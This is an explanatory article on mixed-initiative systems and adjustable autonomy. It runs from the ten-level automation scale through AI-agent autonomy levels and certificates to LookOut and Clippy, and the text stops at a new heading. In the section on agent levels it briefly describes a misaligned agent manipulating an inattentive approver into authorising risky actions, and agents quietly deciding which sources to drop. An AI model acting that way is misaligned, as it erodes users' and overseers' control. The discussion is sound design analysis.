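# Mixed-initiative systems and adjustable autonomy: how people and machines share control

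## What the terms mean and where the ideas came from

A mixed-initiative system is a computer system in which a person and a machine work on the same task and either can take the initiative when better placed to do so. Initiative here means the power to make the next move, whether that is to act, propose, ask or interrupt. Adjustable autonomy, a related idea from robotics and spaceflight, is a design in which the person, the machine or both can change how much the machine may decide while the system is running. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics, automated planning and human factors (the study of how people perform with the equipment they use) have worked on such designs since the 1970s. They share the practical problem that some parts of a job suit the machine and others suit the person, and this division can change during the job.

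### One meeting, four ways

Ana needs to meet two colleagues, Ben and Chloe, for an hour next week. She can arrange the meeting by hand, checking all three calendars for a gap, then writing and sending the invitation. Her calendar program can help by suggesting Tuesday at ten and Thursday at three, and Ana picks one and sends the invitation herself. The program can also draft the whole invitation for Thursday and wait for her approval before sending it. Or it can work automatically, reading Ben's email asking for a meeting, choosing a time and sending the invitations, and Ana finds the appointment in her calendar afterwards.

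When Ana schedules a meeting by hand, she has all the initiative. If a program lists free slots before anyone asks, it takes some of that initiative. Sharing the initiative can help, because Ana remembers that Ben does badly in meetings before lunch and the program has Chloe's flight times.

The four ways are points on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and each point is called a level of automation. If Ana can move the program up and down the scale during the week, its autonomy is adjustable. Roboticists often call this sliding autonomy and set it separately for each subtask, so the program might book the room without asking but always check the time with her. If the program changes the level by itself, perhaps because Ana has fourteen invitations waiting and is falling behind, engineers call this adaptive automation. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while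 a machine carries out the detailed control, as when Ana only tells the program to keep Fridays clear and fit everything else in, then checks the result now and then.

Eventually the program fails to find a slot and hands the problem back to the person. This is a transfer of control, in which the right to decide passes from person to machine or from machine to person. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe write that deciding whether and when to make such transfers is arguably the fundamental research problem in adjustable autonomy.

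One standard way to answer it is to compare the expected utility of each choice, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a correct booking is worth 10 points to Ana, a wrong one loses her 30 because she has to apologize and send new emails, and a question from the program takes away 1. The program estimates an 80% chance that it has understood Ben's email. Booking straight away is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, because Ana's answer prevents a wrong booking, so the program should ask. At 98% confidence, booking is worth 9.2 and asking 8.8, so it should just book. The numbers are hard to estimate, since an interruption bothers Ana much more when she is on the phone.

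### Doing, deciding and changing the division

It helps to keep apart three questions that people often run together: who does the work, who decides, and who may change that division.

When the program drafts the invitation, it does nearly all the work, but Ana still formally decides whether to send it. If she approves forty drafts a week without reading them, the program is deciding in practice. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking "automation bias". It is a good reason to be wary of any design that relies on a person's approval for safety.

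The power to change the division is harder to see, because it can go unused for weeks. Three offices could each have the program draft and Ana approve, yet differ in who can change that arrangement. In the first, Ana can switch off the approval step. In the second, the IT department has locked it on. In the third, the program drops the step after Ana has accepted twenty drafts unchanged. The offices look the same at first, but within days Ana may lose her say over drafts in the third without ever knowingly giving it up. All three arrangements fit the definition in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), which allows a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself to do the adjusting.

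*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) uses a stricter definition, under which each member of the team must have the authority to step in and take control from the other. It divides a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and counts the phases that both the human and the robot may take over. If the person sets the goals and makes the plan while the robot executes it, the count is zero, and the system is not mixed-initiative even though the two share the work. Jiang and Arkin think that several robots described as mixed-initiative should not be called that, and they criticize existing practice as one-sided because people can take control from the robot but it cannot take control from them.

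Whether that is a fault depends on the job. A rover that refuses a command to drive off a ledge has taken control from its operator, and most operators would welcome that, but they might not want it to overrule them about which rock to study. The looser usage requires only that both sides can act, propose, ask or interrupt. It covers more of the systems people have built, and it leaves the right to overrule to be decided case by case.

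### Where the ideas came from

Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed-initiative" to Jaime Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for SCHOLAR, a program that taught students the geography of South America. Earlier teaching programs mostly led students through questions written in advance. Carbonell stored the facts as a semantic network, a web of linked concepts in which Argentina, for example, connects to its capital and its neighbors. SCHOLAR composed its own questions from this network. It could also infer answers that nobody had entered, so students could question the program in very limited English. During the lesson, SCHOLAR marked the parts of the network that the student seemed to have understood.

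It is less clear that the students' questions helped them learn much. Researchers at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm where Carbonell built SCHOLAR, later ran three experiments on a tutorial mode of teaching. Students learned more with it than with the alternative, significantly so in two of the three. The main cause was a practice copied from human tutors, going over the material a second time in greater depth. Letting students ask questions accounted for only a small part of the difference. Designers in this field tend to assume that people benefit from being free to interrupt, and this early evidence only weakly supported that assumption.

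Supervisory control originated separately, in work on machines too far away for anyone to handle directly. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on the problem by the time he and Ferrell published *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (1969). No robot could do a one-off job on the seabed by itself, so engineers kept the human operator's senses and judgment and added computer help where they could. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, a remotely operated system that worked this way. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it did the well-defined subtasks. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and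 for that review they drew up the ten-level scale of automation that engineers still cite.

Meanwhile, dialogue researchers were trying to define what it means to have the initiative in a conversation. In 1999 James Allen of the University of Rochester set out four degrees of initiative in one of the three essays in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. The essays followed a series of public debates over whether software agents should take over users' chores or leave users in control.

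Allen's lowest degree is unsolicited reporting, in which one party volunteers information out of turn. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, illustrate it with a telephone line for ordering pizza. The system asks what size the caller wants, and the caller asks for a sausage pizza. A rigid program would stall, but a mixed-initiative one records the topping, asks about the size again, and later skips its question about toppings. The second degree is subdialogue initiation, in which one party opens a side conversation, usually to clear up a misunderstanding, and then returns to the main one. The third is fixed subtask initiative, in which one party leads a part of the job agreed in advance, as when Ana's program always finds the room. The highest is negotiated initiative, in which the parties work out who should lead. Ramakrishnan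 and colleagues give the example of a husband and wife who both have news and must settle who goes first.

Taking turns does not make a dialogue mixed-initiative. A caller who orders a pizza by answering each question as the system asks it never takes the initiative. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count thirteen ways to give a size, a topping and a crust over one, two or three utterances, and all are mixed-initiative except the one that follows the system's script. They also acknowledge that people cannot always agree on who has the initiative at a given moment.

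In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Michael Brown distinguish leading the conversation from leading the task. If Ana proposes Thursday and her program replies that Ben is on leave that day, the program briefly leads the conversation, but Ana still has to fix the plan. If the program adds that Friday at two would suit everyone, it has begun to lead the task as well. A designer may well want a machine that often corrects but rarely proposes, and a single setting for "initiative" would not let the designer specify both.

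At NASA, interest in adjustable autonomy grew out of a shortage of people. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost (1999) attributes the growth of automation in space control systems to cuts in operations staff and better technology. Dorais and colleagues had already considered a crewed Mars mission with a hypothetical launch in 2014. Dozens of people monitored a space shuttle's systems around the clock, but the Mars timeline gave each member of an eight-person crew one hour a day for all monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. Dorais and colleagues expected a crew of six at most. Controllers on Earth could not make up the difference by operating equipment directly, because a radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back.

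Full autonomy was no answer either, because nobody could build a rover that would go off for ten days and come home with interesting samples. Dorais and colleagues argued that it is simpler to design a control system that can call on a human for help than one that must handle every situation alone. Their imagined Mars base runs on such arrangements. Crew members lift trays of wheat onto a robot, the robot carries them to the harvesting area, and it brings back seedlings for the crew to put in place. They also noticed that "level of autonomy" can mean at least four things:

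- how complex a command the machine can carry out ("go straight 10 meters" against "find evidence of stratification in a rock")
- how many of its subsystems it controls, such as the wheels alone or the wheels and the science instruments
- when it will override manual control, for instance to block a harmful command
- how long it runs unattended, whether a day or a year

A machine can be high on one of these and low on another, so it is often unclear what it means to call one system "more autonomous" than another.

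### Why it matters now

For decades this subject interested mainly people who worked with spacecraft, aircraft or research robots, but AI agents have made it more widely relevant. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. When someone asks it to fix a fault in a program, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, often for long stretches without human input. Its designers have to decide when it should consult a person. The crudest method is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed machine action before it runs. A person who has to approve every action will be interrupted constantly and will probably stop reading the prompts carefully. Without any prompts, the person finds out what the agent did only afterwards. Having the person monitor the agent instead is also difficult,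 because people who have watched automation work for a while get worse at noticing a failure and taking over, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem.

Despite the research of the 1990s, *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of search systems that people talk to, still lists as an open question when a system can take the initiative without disrupting the conversation. Agents built on language models complicate this because, as *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) points out, they shape which information and options a user sees. Ana will have more trouble objecting to a good slot the program left out than rejecting a bad one it shows her.

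Ten cases give a fair picture of how designers have divided control between people and machines. The first is Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which much later work borrows from or disputes. Two come from the office. LookOut is the scheduling assistant that Horvitz (1999) used to explain his *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, and Electric Elves is a set of agents that handled a research group's daily arrangements. Three come from space, where communication delays force designers to decide how much a machine should do on its own. They are Remote Agent, a planner that commanded a spacecraft; MAPGEN, which people used to build daily plans for two Mars rovers; and the Perseverance rover, for which a language model drafted routes. The next three are robots that share control with their operators, laboratory experiments on how automation affects the person supervising it, and automated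 cars, which have to hand control back to a driver or ask a remote helper. The most recent is Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. The cases differ in who may take control back and in the consequences of a mistake, which range from a misplaced appointment to a lost spacecraft or a dead pedestrian. Most involve people doing real work or taking part in measured trials, so there is a record of what happened as well as what the designers intended.

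## The ten-level scale of automation and its successors

In their 188-page review of undersea remote control, Sheridan and Verplank considered automation along with how well sensing and control fit together and what each underwater task demands. The ten-level scale of automation is the part of the review that spread, and engineers have since applied it to many other kinds of computerized systems.

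It is easiest to understand for a single decision. Suppose a pipe on the seabed is leaking and one of several valves has to be shut. The ten levels are roughly these:

1. The operator works out what to do, and the computer at most carries it out.
2. The computer lists the valves that could be shut.
3. The computer lists them and recommends one, which the operator can ignore.
4. The computer picks one valve, and the operator shuts it or doesn't.
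5. The computer picks a valve and shuts it if the operator approves.
6. The computer picks a valve, announces its choice, and shuts the valve unless the operator stops it in time.
7. The computer shuts the valve and always reports this afterwards.
8. The computer shuts the valve and reports this only if the operator asks.
9. The computer shuts the valve and reports this only if it calculates that the operator should know.
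10. The computer also determines whether to shut a valve at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The most important division on the scale is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the valve stays open until the operator acts. At level 6, the machine no longer needs consent and closes the valve unless the operator vetoes this, so the valve closes even if the operator has fallen asleep. From level 7 upward, the operator cannot veto the action and at best finds out afterwards.

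A veto is of little use without enough time to exercise it. The 1978 wording of level 6 required the computer to give notice in plenty of time. Sheridan revised the scale in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and the new wording required only a "restricted time", which a designer could provide with a three-second countdown.

At levels 7, 8 and 9 the machine does the same work and differs only in how much it tells the operator. The scale therefore uses one number for both how much the machine decides and how much the operator knows about it, although the two can vary independently. For example, a machine that waits for approval is at level 5 whether it explains in full why it chose a valve or gives no reason, but without a reason the operator has little basis for refusing.

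The lowest levels of the scale are also defined inconsistently. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the original lowest levels, from 1978, as ones where a human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. In the 2000 version, which later writers often print under Sheridan and Verplank's names, the computer gives no help at level 1. The difference matters when classifying systems like SUPERMAN, a remotely operated arm from the same laboratory. Its operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt: grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees, and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, moved back and tried again. The operator had made every decision in advance, and the computer then did the whole job. This is level 1 under the 1978 wording, but it is hard to place under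 the 2000 wording.

### Rating four functions separately

The 2000 revision, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each function gets its own level of automation, so a system has four ratings instead of one.

In an invented example, a car with a collision-warning system is traveling at 25 meters per second, 40 meters behind a truck doing 15. Radar measures the gap and how fast it is closing, and the computer divides 40 meters by the closing speed of 10 meters per second to get four seconds to impact. When the time falls to 2.5 seconds, a buzzer sounds, but the driver still has to choose between braking and swerving, and then do it. The system's automation profile is therefore high for gathering and analyzing information, and low for choosing and carrying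 out an action.

On the ten-level scale, this system would sit at or near the bottom because it never proposes an action. But the four ratings show that it has taken over much of the job of keeping a lookout, so a driver who comes to rely on the buzzer is at risk if the radar misses something.

If the manufacturer adds automatic braking in the last second before impact, all four ratings are high, at least for that second. A system can also be high on choosing and low on acting. For example, the collision-avoidance system in an airliner tells the pilots to climb or descend, but they normally fly the maneuver themselves.

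Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used the model to recommend how much to automate. For air traffic control, they favored a lot of automation in gathering and analyzing information, but wanted the machine to choose only where a wrong choice carried little risk. This is sensible advice, but a machine that only analyzes information can still make part of the choice. If a display highlights one pair of aircraft out of thirty as a likely conflict, the controller will look at that pair first and may never get to the others.

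People still use the ten levels to describe systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covered 36 papers on software that helps people explore data through charts and similar displays. It found only five of the ten levels in use. In 20 of the papers, the software offered the user a few options. The most automated systems acted on their own, then informed the user. The review also points out that a system can be mixed-initiative without being highly automated.

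### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop thinking in terms of levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, objected that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. A vehicle may also need different amounts of human help during a mission, though levels suggest that it runs at one setting throughout. For example, a drone might fly itself to an area, wait for a person to pick out what to look at, and then need help landing in a crosswind.

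Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods went further the next year in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Two of their myths are that autonomy is a single quantity and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development. Dorais and colleagues had already noticed that the word "autonomy" has several meanings, and Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished between a machine's ability to look after itself and its freedom from outside control. A robot that can cross a building alone but must ask permission at each door has plenty of ability and little freedom. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner that runs unsupervised and often gets stuck under the sofa has plenty of freedom and little ability, a combination that would be dangerous in a larger machine.

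Their other main complaint was that levels hide the joint work. A scale treats a task as something to delegate, in whole or in part, but much of the difficulty lies in interdependence: what each party has to know about the other, and when each needs help. Johnson and others later built a design method, coactive design, around this idea. Sheridan's group had noticed something similar in 1978, when they distinguished trading control, where the operator hands a task over completely to the computer, from sharing it, where both work on the same task at the same time. When sharing, the computer might relieve the operator of some effort or extend what the operator could do. The ten levels describe who decides and who is told, so they don't cover shared control, such as an operator and a computer steering the same arm.

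Rating four functions separately weakens the complaint about a single quantity, but the complaint about joint work is nearly as strong as before. Two collision-warning systems can have identical ratings on all four functions even if one shows the driver which vehicle it is tracking and the other only buzzes. Only the first system lets the driver notice when it has locked on to the wrong vehicle.

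In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long argued for keeping users in control, criticized the ten-level scale's assumption that the machine can gain control only if the person loses it. He called the scale "mind-limiting" and proposed separate axes for the amount of automation and the amount of human control, with designers aiming high on both. He also complained that the widely used levels for self-driving cars repeated the same unnecessary trade-off.

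A digital camera is a good example of what he had in mind. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can override the settings. SUPERMAN was arguably another example. The arm removed the nut on its own, but the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

This is convincing for a whole job but much less so for a single decision. The photographer has so much control partly because the camera automates the things most photographers don't want to decide. An airbag has a few hundredths of a second to inflate, so nobody can consent to it or veto it, and more automation does mean the person has less control at that moment. The ten levels describe that kind of case reasonably well, but it is misleading to use one of them to sum up a whole car or a whole working day.

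Researchers who study operators also had doubts. In the lead paper of a journal special issue, David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioned whether models built on levels help designers. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed, including that designers should not use some of the levels at all and that levels do not determine who is responsible for the outcome. In a reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence. They added that models based on how one person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial settings to the problems that designers of real plants face.

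The usual defense of these scales is that they describe designs rather than prescribe them. On this view, saying that a system is at level 6 gives people useful information about it without recommending more automation. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats level 10 as the goal, since the 1978 scale doesn't rank higher levels as better. It works less well for the 2000 model, which was proposed as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. It is reasonable to ask whether decisions based on that model turn out well.

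Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, therefore defended the model on other grounds, arguing that it leads to a prediction about trade-offs and that simplifying it in some places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The prediction is roughly that more automation helps while the machine works but makes it harder for the person to recover when the machine fails. Because experiments can test this prediction, the model is easier to defend than a set of labels would be.

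### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Work on AI agents has revived the practice of dividing autonomy into levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a designer has built an agent to operate without the user's involvement.

| Level and role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
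|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Call on the agent when needed, and accept or ignore its suggestions |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the work directly, divide up the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, pause the agent, ask it to change or redo something |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Choose in advance which actions need approval, approve or refuse them, supply passwords |
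| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

To show what changes between levels, Feng and colleagues give the same agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on demand. At level 2 the user might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis. At level 3 the agent writes the plan, and a user who wants to see the research questions before any numbers has to ask for that change. The level 4 agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments, and the level 5 agent just delivers a finished report.

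The differences between levels show more clearly in how an agent handles small obstacles than in its plans. Suppose the agent can't open an article. A level 2 agent tells the user, who decides whether the article matters enough to pursue. A level 4 agent asks for a password if it meets a login screen, and otherwise leaves the article out. A level 5 agent keeps trying other approaches or changes its plan to avoid the problem. At that level, the user no longer has any say over which sources the report relies on, even though nobody asked for the agent to make that decision.

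The need for human consent also decreases more gradually than on the ten-level scale, where it ends between two neighboring levels. A collaborator can take over the work directly, while a consultant may only be able to send the agent a message. An approver can still refuse, but only when an action is on the list or the agent can't solve a problem alone. An observer can only switch the agent off.

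Feng and colleagues don't treat the higher levels as better. They suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions they see are closed test environments and tasks so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

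Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator and runs sums all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse, write files and run code, but keeps checking with its user, has high agency and low autonomy.

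This is plainly right as a statement about what designers can do, and it usefully corrects the idea that better models must get less supervision. But the level may not stay where the designer set it. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and they warn that a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with the user's) might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The agent would then have more autonomy than any designer had decided to give it.

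### Certificates, and whether the old objections still apply

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. An outside body would then run private tests before issuing the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest this body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, the certificate would need renewing.

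Other developers and agents could also read the certificate. That would help someone building a system from several agents, because a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate little and be hard to steer.

The certificates depend on measuring an agent's level, but the proposed test partly measures capability, which the levels were supposed to leave out. In this test, which Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a tester adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round either because its designer built it to wait for a person or because it is bad at the tasks.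 A reckless, incompetent agent that never consults anyone could need a great deal of help to succeed and so receive a low level, even though it is exactly the kind of agent a certificate ought to flag. A better test would also record what the agent does when it should ask and nobody answers.

By 2026 researchers were using the five levels to classify real products. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were harder to place because a customer sets up an agent at level 1 or 2, making most of the decisions, but the finished agent may then run at levels 3 to 5, sometimes without a person starting it.

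The Defense Science Board's objection fits that last group well, because the same product operates at different levels at different times. A single number can also hide differences within a task. In the economics report example, the level 4 agent picks the datasets and drops some articles on its own, then asks the user to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. Rating the four functions separately would show that the user has some say over the formatting but very little over the evidence.

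The new scheme handles joint work better than the old one. It starts from what the user does, and level 2 is largely about dividing tasks, reporting problems and handing work back and forth. Feng and colleagues also leave open for designers the questions of how to hand over smoothly and when an agent should consult its user. However, their "user" can be another AI agent, so a level 2 certificate might describe an agent that collaborates closely with other software, with no person involved. Anyone relying on certificates to keep people in charge would have to check who the user is.

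Shneiderman's objection is the hardest to answer. The scheme defines autonomy as operating without the user's involvement, so more autonomy means less involvement by definition. But the scheme also removes controls as the level rises, and that is a choice. An agent could work alone for six hours and still let its user stop it, edit its files or undo its last twenty changes. Long unattended work doesn't require removing the takeover button at level 3, or everything but the off-switch at level 5. A buyer would learn more from a certificate that listed those controls one by one than from the level.

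## LookOut: when should software act, ask or wait?

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences whether software should take the initiative or leave it to the user. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents, which learn a person's interests and act on them without waiting for a command.

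In the excerpts published as Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Shneiderman shows a chart of 4,700 juvenile justice cases, plotted by the offender's age and the number of days officials took to decide on treatment. Some odd lines on the chart looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every such pattern, though a person can spot one in a tenth of a second. He also worried that people who think of the computer as the active party would stop taking responsibility for what it does.

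Maes replied that people delegate plenty of jobs they could learn to do. She wouldn't repair her own car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. One of her lab's agents would sell a used CD for its owner, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9 over two months.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that agents need a good direct interface underneath them, that users must be able to bypass them, and that she had picked tasks where errors would do little harm. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to adaptive software that works out of sight, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. But neither explained how a program should decide, at a particular moment, whether to step in. Two years later, Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a way to calculate this.

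### From an email to a decision

LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Suppose Ana opens a message from Ben proposing to meet for an hour on Thursday at three. A text classifier estimates the probability that she will want to see her calendar or schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut waits, asks Ana whether she wants help, or acts. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

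If LookOut acts, it searches the message for a date and time, counting from the day Ben wrote it, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email means today. It then opens the calendar with a draft appointment, which Ana can correct and save. LookOut decides only whether to interrupt her. It sits at about level 5 on the ten-level scale because she still has to save the appointment. A bad guess wastes a few seconds of her time and affects nobody else, unlike the decisions Electric Elves handled for a whole team.

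To derive the rule, give each outcome a value. These numbers are invented:

| | Ana wants to schedule | Ana doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut waits | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| LookOut asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

We can first compare acting with waiting, using *p* for the probability that Ana wants to schedule. The expected utility of acting is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or *p*. The expected utility of waiting is 0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.5*p*. The two are equal when 1.5*p* = 0.8, so LookOut should act if *p* is above about 0.53 and wait if it is below.

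The threshold depends only on how much worse acting is than waiting when Ana doesn't want help (0.8) and how much better it is when she does (0.7). It equals the first difference divided by the sum of both, 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7). The threshold rises if unwanted help becomes more annoying and falls if wanted help becomes more useful.

Asking is worth 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.2*p*. It is worth more than waiting when *p* is above 0.2 / 0.7, about 0.29, and less than acting when *p* is above 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. So LookOut waits below 0.29, asks between 0.29 and 0.75, and acts above 0.75.

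If Ana is busy, these thresholds may rise or fall depending on why, so a program needs to detect more than the fact that she is busy. Suppose she is absorbed in a report, and an unwanted appointment window is now worth −0.5 and an unwanted question 0.4. LookOut should then wait until the probability that she wants help reaches 0.44, and act only above 0.82. But if she is rushing to clear her inbox, the main change may be that missing help she wants is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3. LookOut should then start asking at 0.22.

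Asking isn't always a sensible compromise either. If an unwanted question were worth only 0.2 in the original table, asking would never be the best choice, and LookOut should go straight from waiting to acting once the probability reaches 0.53.

Users could change LookOut's default values or set the two thresholds directly. The rule gives a machine a reason to ask only while it is unsure what the person wants. This limit matters more for a capable AI system than for a calendar assistant.

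### Timing, and doing less

Even help that Ana wants can come too early, while she is still reading. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. The time was short for brief messages, rose with message length, and then leveled off, forming an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to set how long it waited before offering help. It could also fit a new curve to a particular user, or wait a fixed time if the user preferred.

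When LookOut can't find a definite date and time, it does less. If Ben writes "sometime next week", it opens Ana's calendar at next week and leaves her to choose the slot, because finishing the appointment herself takes less time than undoing a wrong one.

This is one of Horvitz's twelve principles, which fall into four groups by purpose:

- Deciding whether to step in: offer automation that beats doing the job by hand, allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the costs and benefits of acting, and ask when an answer would settle an important doubt.
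- Choosing the moment: take account of what the user is attending to.
- Keeping mistakes cheap: make the service easy to start and stop, limit the harm from bad guesses, do less when unsure, and let the user correct or finish the result.
- Getting along with the user over time: follow ordinary manners, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from what the user does.

The third group is the most useful to a designer who doubts the classifier, because it is written for a program that will often be wrong. If Ana ignores a question from LookOut, the program waits, makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. It waits longer when it estimates a higher probability that she wants help.

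Shneiderman had closed the debate by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks, but Horvitz's paper doesn't include one. It doesn't report the classifier's accuracy or the number of unwanted interruptions, and it doesn't compare how fast people scheduled meetings with and without LookOut. The accuracy matters because a threshold of 0.75 is of little use if only half the messages scored at 0.75 are about scheduling. The paper makes a good argument for a way of designing assistants, but it doesn't show that LookOut helped anyone.

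### Lumiere and the paperclip

Horvitz had been working on the same problem since 1993 in a project called Lumière, which tried to infer when people using Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet needed help. According to *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, the team began with "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Excel experts in another room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user thought came from an experimental help system.

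The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice was also surprisingly harmful, because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. This convinced the experts that they had guessed right, so they sent more of the same wrong advice. With practice, the experts gave less advice and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to...").

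The prototype looked for similar signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus followed by a pause. From these it computed probabilities for about 40 kinds of problem and the probability that the user would welcome help right away. If that last probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions and a slider for more or fewer interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed. The same help didn't appear again until the system's estimate of the most likely problems changed.

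Microsoft released a descendant of this work in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character whose default form was a paperclip, soon known as Clippy. It covered far more possible user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program. But it kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only the user's last few actions, and did not calculate when to interrupt. The probabilistic part ran only when the user asked for help. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team used fairly simple rules to make the character appear with tips, and that his group worried this would distract people.

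The best-known rule fired when someone typed "Dear", a name and the return key. Steven Sinofsky, in *Hardcore Software*, his memoir of working at Microsoft, calls this the real mistake. Clicking "yes" launched a complicated tool full of options that most people never used. Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whose research had influenced the character's design, adds in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that the offer came back every time, no matter how often the user had refused it.

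Someone who types "Dear Ben" is very likely writing a letter, so the program's guess was probably right. But the offer was useful only if that person wanted help, and after ten refusals the probability of that is close to zero. A simple count of refusals would have stopped this particular offer. Nass thought that correcting such behavior would have taken advanced AI, which may be true of learning a user's preferences in general.

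Sinofsky and Horvitz disagree about the larger cause. Sinofsky says that deciding when the assistant should appear was the hardest part, and that Office had too many commands for the AI methods of the time. He also says it hurt when the researcher behind those methods later blamed Microsoft for using too little of his technology. In Horvitz's favor, the product never included the part of Lumiere designed to control interruptions. Nobody knows whether millions of users would have put up with a version that did.

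The character was also part of the problem. For his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz combined interviews with an experiment and found that an assistant's appearance, manners and even its label could change how people responded. Nass showed that such responses shift easily. At Microsoft's request, he built a version that asked whether its answer had helped and, if the user said no, offered to send an angry email to Microsoft. All 25 people who tried it liked it, although its help was no better. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only how much people like an assistant.

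Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, calling it no longer necessary or useful. The company retired the Assistant in 2007.

### Unrequested help from language models

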